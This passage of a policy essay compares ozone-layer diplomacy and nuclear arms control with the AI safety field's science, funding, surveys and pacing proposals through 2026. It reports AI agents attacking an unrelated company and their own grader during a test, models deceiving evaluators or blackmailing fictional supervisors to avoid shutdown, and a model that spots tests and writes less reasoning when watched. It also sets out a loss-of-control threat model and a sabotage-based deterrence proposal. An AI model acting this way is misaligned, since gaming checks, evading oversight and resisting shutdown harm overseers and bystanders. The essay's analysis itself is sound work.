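2. In the stratosphere, strong ultraviolet light splits the molecules and frees chlorine atoms.
3. A chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, which leaves ordinary oxygen and a molecule of chlorine monoxide.
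4. The chlorine monoxide meets a loose oxygen atom, and the two form ordinary oxygen and free the chlorine again.

The chlorine atom can then repeat steps 3 and 4. Each round turns one ozone molecule and one loose oxygen atom into two molecules of ordinary oxygen. The process stops when the chlorine forms another compound, such as hydrogen chloride, but by then a single atom may have destroyed thousands of ozone molecules.

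Scientists found the parts of this mechanism separately, and mostly by accident. The British inventor James Lovelock detected CFCs in the air with an instrument he had designed, but assumed they were harmless. In 1973 Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone, who were studying rocket exhaust at the University of Michigan, worked out that chlorine could destroy ozone in a chain reaction, but knew of no large source of chlorine in the stratosphere. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, at the University of California, Irvine, identified CFCs as the source in a paper in *Nature* in June 1974.

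### Ten years of changing estimates

Calculating how much ozone would disappear was much harder. According to Haas's *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), at least 192 chemical reactions and 48 light-driven processes take place in the stratosphere, and most computer models included no more than about 150 of them. Chemists had to measure each reaction's speed in a laboratory. In 1977 a new measurement showed that one reaction ran many times faster than the modellers had assumed, which is a large part of why the next official estimate was so much higher.

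Molina and Rowland had predicted an ozone loss of 7 to 13 per cent over a century, according to Reason's sceptical account, *The Hole Story* (1992). The table gives the later estimates by US National Academy of Sciences panels and the decisions that followed each.

| Year | Estimate of eventual ozone loss | What governments did next |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 7.5% | American agencies phased out most CFC sprays, with a ban in 1978 |
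| 1979 | 16.5% | The European Community cut its use in sprays by 30% and capped production capacity, well above actual output; an American plan to limit all uses stalled |
| 1982 | 5–9% | No new limits |
| 1984 | 2–4% | The Vienna Convention of March 1985 promised research but no limits |

Governments clearly did not regulate in step with the estimates of ozone loss. The United States banned CFC sprays when the estimate was 7.5 per cent and did almost nothing more when it doubled. Sprays were easy to give up because pumps and other propellants could replace CFCs cheaply. The American agencies had moved faster than the Academy advised. Resources' *Aerosol sprays timing the phaseout* contrasted their decisions with the Academy's "go-slow attitude" and with the caution of Japan and most of Europe.

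The revisions changed the expected number of skin cancers. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported an Academy estimate that each 1 per cent of ozone lost would cause 12,000 to 30,000 more cases. If cases rise in proportion to ozone loss, the 1979 figure implied roughly 200,000 to 500,000 extra cases, and the 1984 figure 24,000 to 120,000. Reason added that by 1984 the Academy thought total ozone might increase, because other gases people were emitting could offset the effect of CFCs.

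Not everyone accepted that such estimates meant much. *New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980) compared the Academy's 16.5 per cent with a British government report that considered the subject too poorly understood for such figures. The measurements gave the sceptics some support. In 1981 chemical manufacturers sent the ozone committee of the United Nations Environment Programme, or UNEP, three statistical analyses of ozone between 1970 and 1979, by the University of Wisconsin, Princeton and the chemical company DuPont. All three found a small increase, within the margin of error. The lower end of that margin was a fall of only about half a per cent.

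Within five years, the official estimates differed by a factor of at least four. Rathjens and Wohlstetter had been about as far apart on how many Minuteman missiles would survive an attack. The chemists' disagreement was easier to work on, because they could remeasure a doubtful reaction in the laboratory and a critic in another country could repeat the measurement.

### The hole that nobody had predicted

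In May 1985, two months after the Vienna Convention, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that spring ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen to about 40 per cent below its 1960s level. No model had predicted a loss like this.

Benedick (2005), who had been the chief American negotiator, told the Senate in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* that the British group hesitated to publish because the result seemed too fantastic. Satellites had passed over the hole for years, but their software had treated such low ozone readings as errors. The readings were kept, and in August 1985 Donald Heath of NASA used them to show pictures of the hole.

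The pictures did not show what had caused the hole. Some scientists thought that changing winds were bringing up ozone-poor air, and others suspected the solar cycle. In 1986 the American chemist Susan Solomon and her colleagues proposed that chlorine was responsible, through reactions that the models had left out. Very thin clouds form in the Antarctic stratosphere in winter. On the surface of the cloud particles, hydrogen chloride and another compound that normally keeps chlorine inactive react with each other and release chlorine gas. When the sun returns in spring, it splits the gas into atoms that attack ozone. This would also explain why the hole appeared so suddenly, after chlorine over Antarctica had risen from a natural 0.6 parts per billion to about two with no visible effect.

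Solomon led an expedition to Antarctica that same year and found unusual amounts of active chlorine compounds. In August and September 1987 a larger expedition flew a converted spy plane into the hole. As the plane entered, its instruments recorded a sharp rise in chlorine monoxide and a fall in ozone. Chlorine monoxide forms when chlorine reacts with ozone, so this was the strongest evidence yet that chlorine was causing the hole, and winds could not easily explain it. The scientists announced their first results on 30 September.

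### Scientists and officials

By then governments had agreed on a treaty. Haas, who interviewed more than thirty-five people involved, attributes the agreement largely to an epistemic community of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials. Its members collected the evidence, took it to governments and manufacturers, and in some cases gained control of the channels through which decisions passed. In his view, their most important success was influencing the United States and DuPont, the largest producer, because other governments and companies then had to respond to those two.

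Their main channel in Washington was the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Under a 1977 amendment to the Clean Air Act, the agency could regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to harm the ozone layer and so endanger health, so it did not have to wait for proof. The same law required it to report to Congress on the subject every two years.

In 1981 the EPA asked the Academy's research arm, the National Research Council, for a new review, which appeared in 1982 as *Causes and Effects of Stratospheric Ozone Reduction*. The committee on atmospheric chemistry included Michael McElroy of Harvard. A chart drawn from Haas's study, *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, lists McElroy as a member, along with Rowland, Molina, Stolarski, Cicerone and Farman.

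UNEP did similar work between governments. Its director, the Egyptian biologist Mostafa Tolba, wanted a strong treaty. In April 1987 UNEP brought modellers together to compare what their models predicted under the same possible limits on CFCs. The results agreed well enough for Tolba to tell delegates at the next round of talks that opponents could no longer hide behind scientific disagreement.

Haas's list also includes Benedick and his superior at the State Department, John Negroponte, which weakens it. If officials count as members because they accepted the scientists' case, their support for a treaty can't also be evidence that the community influenced the government. People who were not members and changed their minds are better evidence.

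The British government, for example, opposed strong controls and, according to Benedick, stopped paying for the Antarctic research that had found the ozone hole. American chemical manufacturers, who wanted the question settled one way or the other, replaced the funding. British government scientists reviewed the evidence in 1987 and 1988, and by the autumn of 1988 Margaret Thatcher, the prime minister and a chemist by training, was calling for faster action.

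### A treaty before the proof

In September 1986 a coalition of about 500 American companies that made or used CFCs accepted the idea of international controls. In November the State Department proposed a freeze on CFCs followed by deep cuts. Benedick told a Senate hearing that bills to limit CFCs in the United States alone had helped his negotiations. American producers feared such a law more than a treaty, because a treaty would bind their foreign competitors too.

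The European Community resisted strong controls. Company executives sat on its delegations, and Benedick says his team once found an official European instruction on the letterhead of Atochem, a French producer. Some members of the Reagan administration also tried to weaken the American position, suggesting that people could wear hats and sunglasses instead. The press and Congress mocked the suggestion, and President Reagan approved strong controls.

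Luck also helped. A rotating committee of three countries drafted the Community's position. Britain left it shortly before the final round, which made it easier for the others to accept real cuts.

On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the protocol in Montreal. Industrial countries agreed to freeze their use of five CFCs at the 1986 level, cut it by 20 per cent in 1993 and by half in 1998, and freeze their use of three related chemicals called halons. Developing countries had ten more years to comply. The members would restrict trade in these chemicals with countries that stayed out, and regularly review the limits in light of new evidence.

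Benedick said that the arguments for control still rested on unproven theories when negotiations ended. Thirty years of records showed no clear ozone loss over the latitudes where most people live, and models did not predict any for at least another twenty years at existing emission rates. Most scientists considered the Antarctic hole an anomaly that might have natural causes.

In 1984 and 1985 about 150 scientists from several countries worked on a joint assessment, *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*, which ran to nearly 1,100 pages. They agreed that CFCs were accumulating and would stay in the air for decades or longer, and that continued growth would eventually reduce ozone.

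### DuPont and the phase-out

Three senators asked DuPont to keep an old promise to stop making CFCs if they proved harmful. On 4 March 1988 the company's chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote back that the evidence did not yet call for dramatic cuts. The Senate approved the protocol unanimously on 14 March.

A day later an international panel organised by NASA reported on its re-examination of the ground and satellite records. It found that ozone over the populated parts of the northern hemisphere had fallen by a few per cent between 1969 and 1986, more than the models predicted, and that CFCs were responsible for the Antarctic hole. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making the CFCs covered by the treaty as substitutes became available.

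The treaty's limits now looked inadequate. Suppose, with invented figures, that the air holds 100 units of a CFC, that one unit breaks down each year, and that factories release six. The total grows by five units a year. Halving emissions still lets it grow by two, and only a cut of five-sixths would stop the growth at once. Even that would not have been enough, because scientists had concluded that chlorine had to fall from three parts per billion to two before the Antarctic ozone could recover.

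The EPA's head called for a total ban in September 1988, and the European Community decided the following March to end its use of CFCs by 2000. In June 1990, in London, more than 90 countries agreed to the same deadline and added other chemicals to the list. They also set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for the change.

### Competing explanations

The 1987 treaty came before scientists agreed on the cause of the ozone hole in March 1988, so that agreement could not have produced it. The decision to abolish CFCs came later and fits Haas's account much better than the treaty does.

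In *Ozone Discourses* (1994), Karen Litfin concentrates on the earlier period and argues that the available knowledge supported more than one policy, so the outcome depended on who presented that knowledge and how. European governments took uncertainty as a reason to wait, while American negotiators took it as a reason to act before the damage became irreversible. In her account, officials played an important role by explaining the science to policymakers and drawing attention to atmospheric chlorine, which was much easier to predict than ozone loss. The negotiators had formally set the Antarctic hole aside, but in her view it created "a sense of crisis" that made the case for precaution persuasive.

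Benedick's account is similar, although he says he told his delegation never to exaggerate the science. Litfin convincingly explains why an unexplained hole could matter so much. Her explanation is less helpful on why resistance collapsed so quickly after March 1988, when there was less uncertainty left to frame.

Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), emphasises how scientists and engineers organised their advice. Before 1985 each government could cite its own experts, as the contrasting American and British reports of 1979 show. The joint assessment gave negotiators a common starting point, so they could no longer pick whichever national study suited them.

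After Montreal, panels that included industry engineers reported on how soon each use of CFCs could end. They repeatedly found that CFCs could be phased out sooner than governments had assumed, which made it easier to tighten the limits each time. Parson's explanation covers both the treaty and the phase-out, and it depends less than Haas's on a group that already shared a policy aim.

The other main explanation is that producers saw a profit in the treaty. American companies, unlike European ones, had already lost most of the market for sprays. DuPont had the resources to develop substitutes, but they would cost more than CFCs, and customers would buy them only if every producer faced the same limits. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, argues that the ozone problem was unusually well suited to a technological solution, so the companies that controlled the technology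 had a large influence on the outcome. He thinks the usual picture, in which governments set rules and companies adapt, misses this influence.

Heckert's letter counts against the strongest version of this argument, because a company scheming for a ban would not have refused one three weeks before announcing its withdrawal. But CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of DuPont's sales, so the company could afford to give them up. The panel's report explains why it decided to do so that month.

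Companies that used CFCs also found replacements without waiting for the chemical industry. The telephone company AT&T, for example, worked with a small Florida firm on a citrus-based cleaner for circuit boards.

### What the nuclear strategists lacked

Agreement was possible partly because negotiators could put a number on what they wanted to control, and scientists could measure it in the air. Cold War strategists could use satellites to count missile launchers, which is why the treaties of 1972 limited launchers, but nobody could measure the chance that a war would start.

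Chemists could also test the mechanism of ozone loss, in the laboratory and then from an aircraft inside the ozone hole. Their models turned out to be wrong about Antarctica, but the error became visible within a few years and strengthened the case for action. The strategists had no equivalent way to test the theory of stability, so an equally serious error in it might have stayed hidden for decades.

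The two cases are most alike in their small number of producers. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and two governments owned nearly all the nuclear weapons. But neither DuPont nor the British government stood to gain if another country's ozone layer thinned, whereas each superpower could hope to gain if the other's missiles became vulnerable.

The role of substitutes is harder to judge. They existed for sprays in the 1970s, but those for refrigerators and electronics came after the treaty, which Benedick credits with making the research profitable. Nuclear strategists could offer one good substitute for exposed bombers and silos, the missile submarine, which the Navy was building anyway. They had nothing comparable for the supporters of missile defence, who wanted to protect the population. A treaty against such defences also gave contractors no new product to sell.

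## AI safety researchers measured against the same criteria, 2023–2026

In May 2023 several hundred AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, several Chinese scientists, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award for their work on neural networks. The signatories did not explain how AI might cause extinction, how anyone would recognise the danger in time, or what governments should do. To be an epistemic community in Haas's sense, AI safety researchers would have to agree on all of these questions and share the same values.

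### Who pays for the research

The field is small, as Haas expected such communities to be. EA Crux Project's *Field Building Analysis*, which compiles other people's estimates, reports about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, about 600 of them technical, and $110–130 million a year in philanthropic funding. Such counts are rough because people disagree about what qualifies as safety work.

Government funding for AI safety research overtook philanthropic funding around 2023, according to *A genealogy of AI safety*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, as public bodies in Britain, Canada, Australia, the United States and the European Union began to pay for research. Investors, who expect a profit, have also put about $268 million into safety start-ups.

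AI companies employ many of the technical researchers and can expand the field faster than any donor. Mynavi News (2026) reported in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期* that Anthropic had recently moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. These transfers equal more than a tenth of the field's estimated size in 2025, though some of the transferred staff probably work on security rather than research.

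Wilson's physicists also worked for institutions whose weapons they judged. AI researchers' employers are usually public knowledge, but the researchers' financial stakes are harder to see. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, so an employee who owns some may lose money if governments adopt the rules he recommends, or gain if those rules hurt competitors more.

### Values

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues (2024) made the most detailed case that the field shares values. They describe an "AI safety epistemic community" that formed as overlapping groups merged. Its members include effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, and longtermists, who give great weight to people not yet born. Others study existential risks, which threaten to destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

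The team analysed four kinds of activity and found that they reinforce one another: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. A student might join a reading group, find the forums, take a job at an AI company on the advice of forum members, and then learn from the forums which safety papers to read. The community's members work across industry, universities and policy organisations, which helps their ideas survive setbacks. The community continued after the Future Fund, a large donor, closed in 2022 when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt.

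Ahmed and her colleagues define an epistemic community by shared values and methods of producing knowledge. Unlike Haas, they do not require shared causal beliefs or a shared policy aim, so a group could meet their definition but not his. They also looked where effective altruism is strongest, and deliberately left out the researchers usually grouped under "AI ethics", who focus on harms that AI already causes. Their study is good evidence of a cohesive core, but it does not measure how many AI safety researchers belong to that core.

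Survey figures are evidence that this core exists. *From paperclips to bombs*, a study of LessWrong, reports that 63.9 per cent of users accept consequentialist ethics, which judges actions by their results, and that more than half work in computing. However, many LessWrong users do no safety research, and many safety researchers never post there.

Outside the core, the divisions are sharp. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) uses a network analysis of more than 6,000 papers to show that safety and ethics researchers mostly work with their own side, with only fragile links between the two. The separation has intellectual drawbacks. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that people worried about existential risk escaped academia's baggage by building their own institutions outside universities, but perhaps lost some of academia's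 strengths.

Even people who share the core's concern for humanity's future disagree about how much risk to accept for AI's benefits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), recalls that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. For him, delay therefore means more deaths. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe as low as he does, but cares less about speed, could reasonably want to stop. Donald Brennan and his critics disagreed in much the same way about missile defence.

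### Causal beliefs

Most AI safety researchers accept a general account of how people might lose control of an AI system, which has four steps:

1. Training gives the system aims or habits that its developers did not intend.
2. The system has enough skill and access to act on them in the world.
3. It evades correction, for example by behaving well when people are watching.
4. People can no longer stop it or repair the damage.

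Researchers have seen limited versions of the first three steps, but nobody has seen the fourth. In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and had nothing to do with their task. Amodei says the agents also tried to break into the program grading them, and that similar but less serious incidents have happened across the industry, including at his own company. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) mentions simulations in which models tried to deceive evaluators or blackmail fictional supervisors to avoid being shut down.

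The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chaired, is the field's nearest equivalent to the ozone scientists' joint assessment of 1985. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated an advisory panel. The contributors agree that AI systems are improving quickly but unevenly, that criminals already use them for fraud and cyberattacks, and that determined users can get around many safeguards. They also report that several companies added safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that new models would help a novice make a biological weapon.

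Experts disagree about loss of control. Some think it implausible, others likely, and others improbable but serious enough to prepare for. When the assessment appeared in February 2026, its contributors thought that existing systems lacked the necessary abilities but were improving in some of them. The Hugging Face attack happened five months later, and Amodei concluded from it that a more capable group with similar aims could have done catastrophic damage. A sceptic can reply that the attack did little harm and that OpenAI needs better security for its test environment.

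Surveys measure these beliefs less well than campaigners suggest. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that campaigns for an international halt, told TVW that the median AI researcher in a survey by AI Impacts gave a chance of about 10 per cent that the technology "kills us all". The survey, which Katja Grace and colleagues published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), received answers in late 2023 from 2,778 people who had published at leading conferences. Each respondent saw only one of three versions of the question about the danger.

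| What respondents judged | Median answer |
|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| The same outcome, because people cannot control advanced AI | 10% |
| The same outcome from AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% |

Losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the second answer should be no higher than the first. Mentioning a specific cause seems to have made the outcome more believable, which suggests that many respondents had no settled estimate. The phrase "kills us all" is also too narrow, because the question also covered disempowerment. Most respondents were not safety researchers, but their answers show how far safety concerns have spread. They broadly agreed that safety research deserved more priority but disagreed about whether AI progress should be faster or slower.

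Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found two outlooks, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Seventy-eight per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that systems with very different goals would all find it useful to gain resources and avoid being switched off. The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas. Safety researchers can see this as a sign that they have explained their ideas poorly, while critics can answer that the people who read the literature are those who were already worried.

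Forecasts of timing are difficult to compare because they concern different events. The earliest dates usually refer to AI that automates AI research, after which progress might become much faster. Rodriguez, in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, notes that one of Anthropic's founders thinks this could happen in 2027, referring to Jack Clark, whose estimates The Decoder reported in May 2026. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, which models the speed of AI progress, is more concerned with how long safety will take. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Lifland doubts that a reliable way to control superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, is only a year or two away.

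| Source | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI authors, late 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Even chance by 2047 |
| Clark, May 2026 | An AI system builds its successor with no human involvement | About 30% by 2027, roughly 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Amodei, September 2026 | A group of AI agents could take over the entire internet | Possible within 6–12 months |
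| Lifland, December 2026 | High confidence in how to make superintelligence safe | Needs many years of slowdown |

Researchers who accept both the second and the last of these forecasts expect the danger to arrive before the solution. Much of the disagreement about policy comes from whether researchers accept both forecasts.

### Tests of validity

AI researchers can test the systems they worry about, but nuclear strategists could not test a nuclear war. In a typical safety evaluation, researchers give a model thousands of tasks and record whether it can do something dangerous or breaks its instructions. Companies, governments and independent groups all use these tests, which makes the tests the closest thing the camps have to a shared standard.

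But a system that passes every test may still fail often in use. If a system passes *n* independent tests without a failure, statisticians can say with 95 per cent confidence only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 3,000 clean tests, the true rate could still be 1 in 1,000, which would mean 1,000 failures a day if people used the system a million times a day. Ruling out a rate above one in a million with the same confidence would take about three million clean tests, all resembling real use.

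Navaie (2026) explains in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that most AI research has to show what a system can do, whereas safety research has to show what it will not do, even under pressure. An average score is little evidence of this, because a rare failure may be the one that matters. Aircraft regulators have a similar problem, but they have long records of accidents and know most of the ways an aircraft can fail.

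An AI system may also recognise a test and behave differently, whereas chlorine reacts with ozone in the same way whether or not a chemist is measuring it. Rodriguez describes a recent OpenAI model that could tell about half the time that researchers were testing it, and that wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether the model was safe, and the company released it. In the example above, if the system recognises half the tests and behaves better in those, only 1,500 of the 3,000 tests count, and its failure rate could be 1 in 500. If it recognises all the tests of its most dangerous behaviour, they provide no evidence about that behaviour.

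Independent checking is rare too. Navaie examined ten papers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. None cited an outside replication, audit or adversarial test of its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations seriously and four reported worst-case or adversarial results. He classified all the papers himself and calls the study a pilot. With only ten papers, the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28 per cent. Even that would be far from the ozone case, in which rival laboratories remeasured doubtful reactions.

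Incident reports are harder to dismiss than evaluations because the failures surprised the people running the systems. They also show failures in the systems themselves, not only in models of them. The camps mostly accept that the incidents of 2026 happened but disagree about what they imply. The ozone chemists had a theory that connected a measured amount of chlorine to an expected loss of ozone, even though the number kept changing. AI safety researchers have no accepted formula that connects a given number of disobedient agents to the chance of a catastrophe. Unlike the Cold War strategists, who had a theory of catastrophe but no failures to observe, AI researchers have observed failures but dispute the theory that would connect them to the catastrophe they fear, which has never happened.

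Forecasts have the least authority across camps. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute had 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics discuss their differences for eight weeks. At the end, the typical worried participant still put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at about 20 per cent, and the typical sceptic at about 0.1 per cent. The organisers also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and whose answers would bring the two groups closer. The best one was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, but knowing the answer was expected to close only about a twentieth of the gap.

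Some effective altruists also distrust the field's forecasting models. They object that guessed numbers give a simple model an appearance of rigour that a verbal argument would lack. Defenders reply that a crude model at least makes its assumptions explicit, so others can change them.

### A policy that many could sign

*Activism by the AI Community* (2020) reported doubts that experts on military AI were coherent enough to play the role that opponents of missile defence had played. It still expected AI researchers to remain influential, partly because they had access to senior decision-makers. For some years the community's proposals ranged from voluntary testing to a complete halt, and no single aim had the active support of most members.

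In July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing, which means deliberately controlling the speed of AI development. It said that AI companies might be close to automating their own research, and that competition kept any company or country from slowing down alone. The statement had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to Stan (2026) in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and 1,171 by the next day.

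Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and the start-up Thinking Machines, and Google's head of AI safety. The signatories were employees of AI companies, so the list is weak evidence of opinion in universities or independent institutes. A missing name is also weak evidence of refusal, since people may not have seen the letter or may have worried about their jobs.

The comments beside the signatures show how widely the signatories' views differed. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" that the world had to slow down. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Christian Ryan of Anthropic emphasised the liberties of the free world. The signatories asked only for the ability to slow down, so those who wanted to use it immediately and those who hoped never to need it could both agree.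 Schelling and Halperin's definition of arms control had also been useful because people who disagreed could accept it.

Amodei then argued in September for slowing down now. He had thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later systems. He believes researchers could make good use of an extra year or two with today's models. He proposed that companies first give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies then agree on common limits, and that governments finally seek agreement with rivals such as China. Anthropic committed to the first step.

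### Where the agreement ended

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published different proposals for pacing AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asked for a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and a minimum level of safety for each level of capability. The law would also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the next one, and let government block a model that presented an unacceptable risk. He still considered stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

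In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limiting how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities and requiring companies to prove their safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman would measure progress mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of four means that predicting the next word is, on average, as uncertain as choosing among four equally likely words, so lower perplexity is better.

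The two proposals differ most in who decides. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that Amodei relies on the law, while Altman and Brockman rely on standards shared between companies and do not say who would check compliance. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A limit based on perplexity alone could therefore repeat the mistake of 1972, when the superpowers froze the number of missiles and then added warheads. OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other tests.

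Lifland supports waiting periods but thinks Amodei's are far too short. His group's model suggests that a 60- to 90-day wait on every improvement, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic said it would also try a 14-day wait of its own, which would delay the automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of office work by about four weeks if the company kept to it throughout.

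The company had already postponed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks. In Lifland's model, the postponement has an effect of two or three days because the company's other research continues, although he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. All these figures are medians with wide uncertainty. Lifland would prefer to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing its lead.

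Others, including Hinton and Bengio, signed a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public supported it. Hinton, Bengio and Amodei had all signed the one-sentence 2023 statement on extinction risk, so agreeing on the risk had not settled what to do about it. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further with a bill to permanently outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until federal rules exist. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, two of Lifland's colleagues, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, argued that case-by-case approval would fail because nobody can reliably judge a model's future dangers. They feared that companies would continue as before with official approval.

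Supporters of a national lead make almost the opposite complaint. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, accepts that loss of control is a legitimate worry but thinks people exaggerate it. In Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic* (2026), he predicts that mandatory approval would take years and that "China's gonna win". He also calls such rules regulatory capture, because large companies can afford the costs and small ones cannot. Amodei shares part of this outlook. He supports three bills to restrict exports of advanced chips, and his argument against a pause depends on rivalry with China, which Sacks also cites against regulation.

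Some researchers reject the catastrophe framing. TVW quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who considers centralised control of AI the biggest danger because AI will decide what information people receive. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself, especially on the advice of the company that was winning the race. Matias argues that when AI experts disagree about the science, they are also competing for funding and power. Karpf and Matias might also support embedded evaluators or public audits without accepting that AI could kill everyone. This would resemble the arms controllers' alliance, whose members backed the same measures for different reasons.

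### Promises and laws

Companies had already promised to restrain themselves in safety frameworks that list dangerous levels of capability and the precautions the companies will take before reaching them. Competition weakens these promises. In 2025 OpenAI changed its framework so that it could relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Outsiders also have trouble checking whether a company has kept its word. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that only Anthropic knows when it had meant to start training its next model and when it will decide that its safety work is good enough. The company mentioned a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus on 26 October. The delay is probably real, because a false statement there would carry legal risk. American satellites could count Soviet missile launchers, but satellites cannot verify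 that a company has delayed a training run. Embedded evaluators could verify it if companies gave them the right access.

Some employees want to go further than their companies. *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article reprinted by Ya Libnan, reported that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release, and that some want to stop training new ones. It also reported that Congress had passed no new laws on the subject eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. A voluntary accord the companies signed at the White House in September had brought no real enforcement.

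Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections and take control in January 2027. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects them to try to pass a law, though Trump may resist it. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI doubts that Anthropic will help. He says the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted was an October industry draft that would have overridden some state laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models. He suggested that somebody write the strong bill Amodei's essay describes and see whether Anthropic supports it.

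## Proposals for an AI equivalent of strategic stability

The AI employees who asked in July 2026 for the means to slow down had no shared explanation of why a rival country would slow down too. The arms controllers had one in the idea of strategic stability. They could point to a danger that both superpowers faced, propose measures against it and explain to each government why it should want the other's missiles to be safe from attack.

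The best-known proposal for an AI equivalent of strategic stability is mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed it in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was running Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI models, at the time.

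### Deterrence by sabotage

The proposal begins with what a government would fear if a rival were about to build superintelligence. If the rival kept control of it, it might soon have weapons that could defeat everyone else, perhaps including a missile defence good enough to make nuclear retaliation useless. If the rival lost control, everyone would be in danger. A government that felt threatened either way would try to disable the project before it succeeded. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restate the argument, answer its critics and explain how governments could turn this impulse into deterrence:

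1. Each government watches its rivals' largest AI projects, at first through espionage.
2. It tells its rivals which activities it would act against. The main one is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers.
3. If a rival goes ahead anyway, the government sabotages the project. It might begin by covertly spoiling training runs and go as far as physical attacks on data centres.
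4. A rival that expects this avoids the activity or chooses a less dangerous method.
5. Since neither side can win by surprise, both have a reason to accept verification, such as checks on where advanced chips are and inspections of data centres.

Hendrycks and Khoja think governments could already carry out such sabotage. The largest data centres cost billions of dollars and are hard to hide underground because they give off so much heat, most AI companies have lax security, and the supply of advanced chips depends on a fragile chain of producers. Companies could improve their security, but doing so would slow them down. MAIM therefore requires each country to see what the other is doing and to avoid protecting its own projects so heavily that it alarms the other.

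MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction, but MAIM threatens an attack before the rival has done any harm, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They hope it would last for some years, until governments could agree on something easier to verify.

### Whether the threat would work

In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubted that sabotage would deter anyone. They argued, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that a country loses about as much by halting its AI programme as by having it sabotaged.

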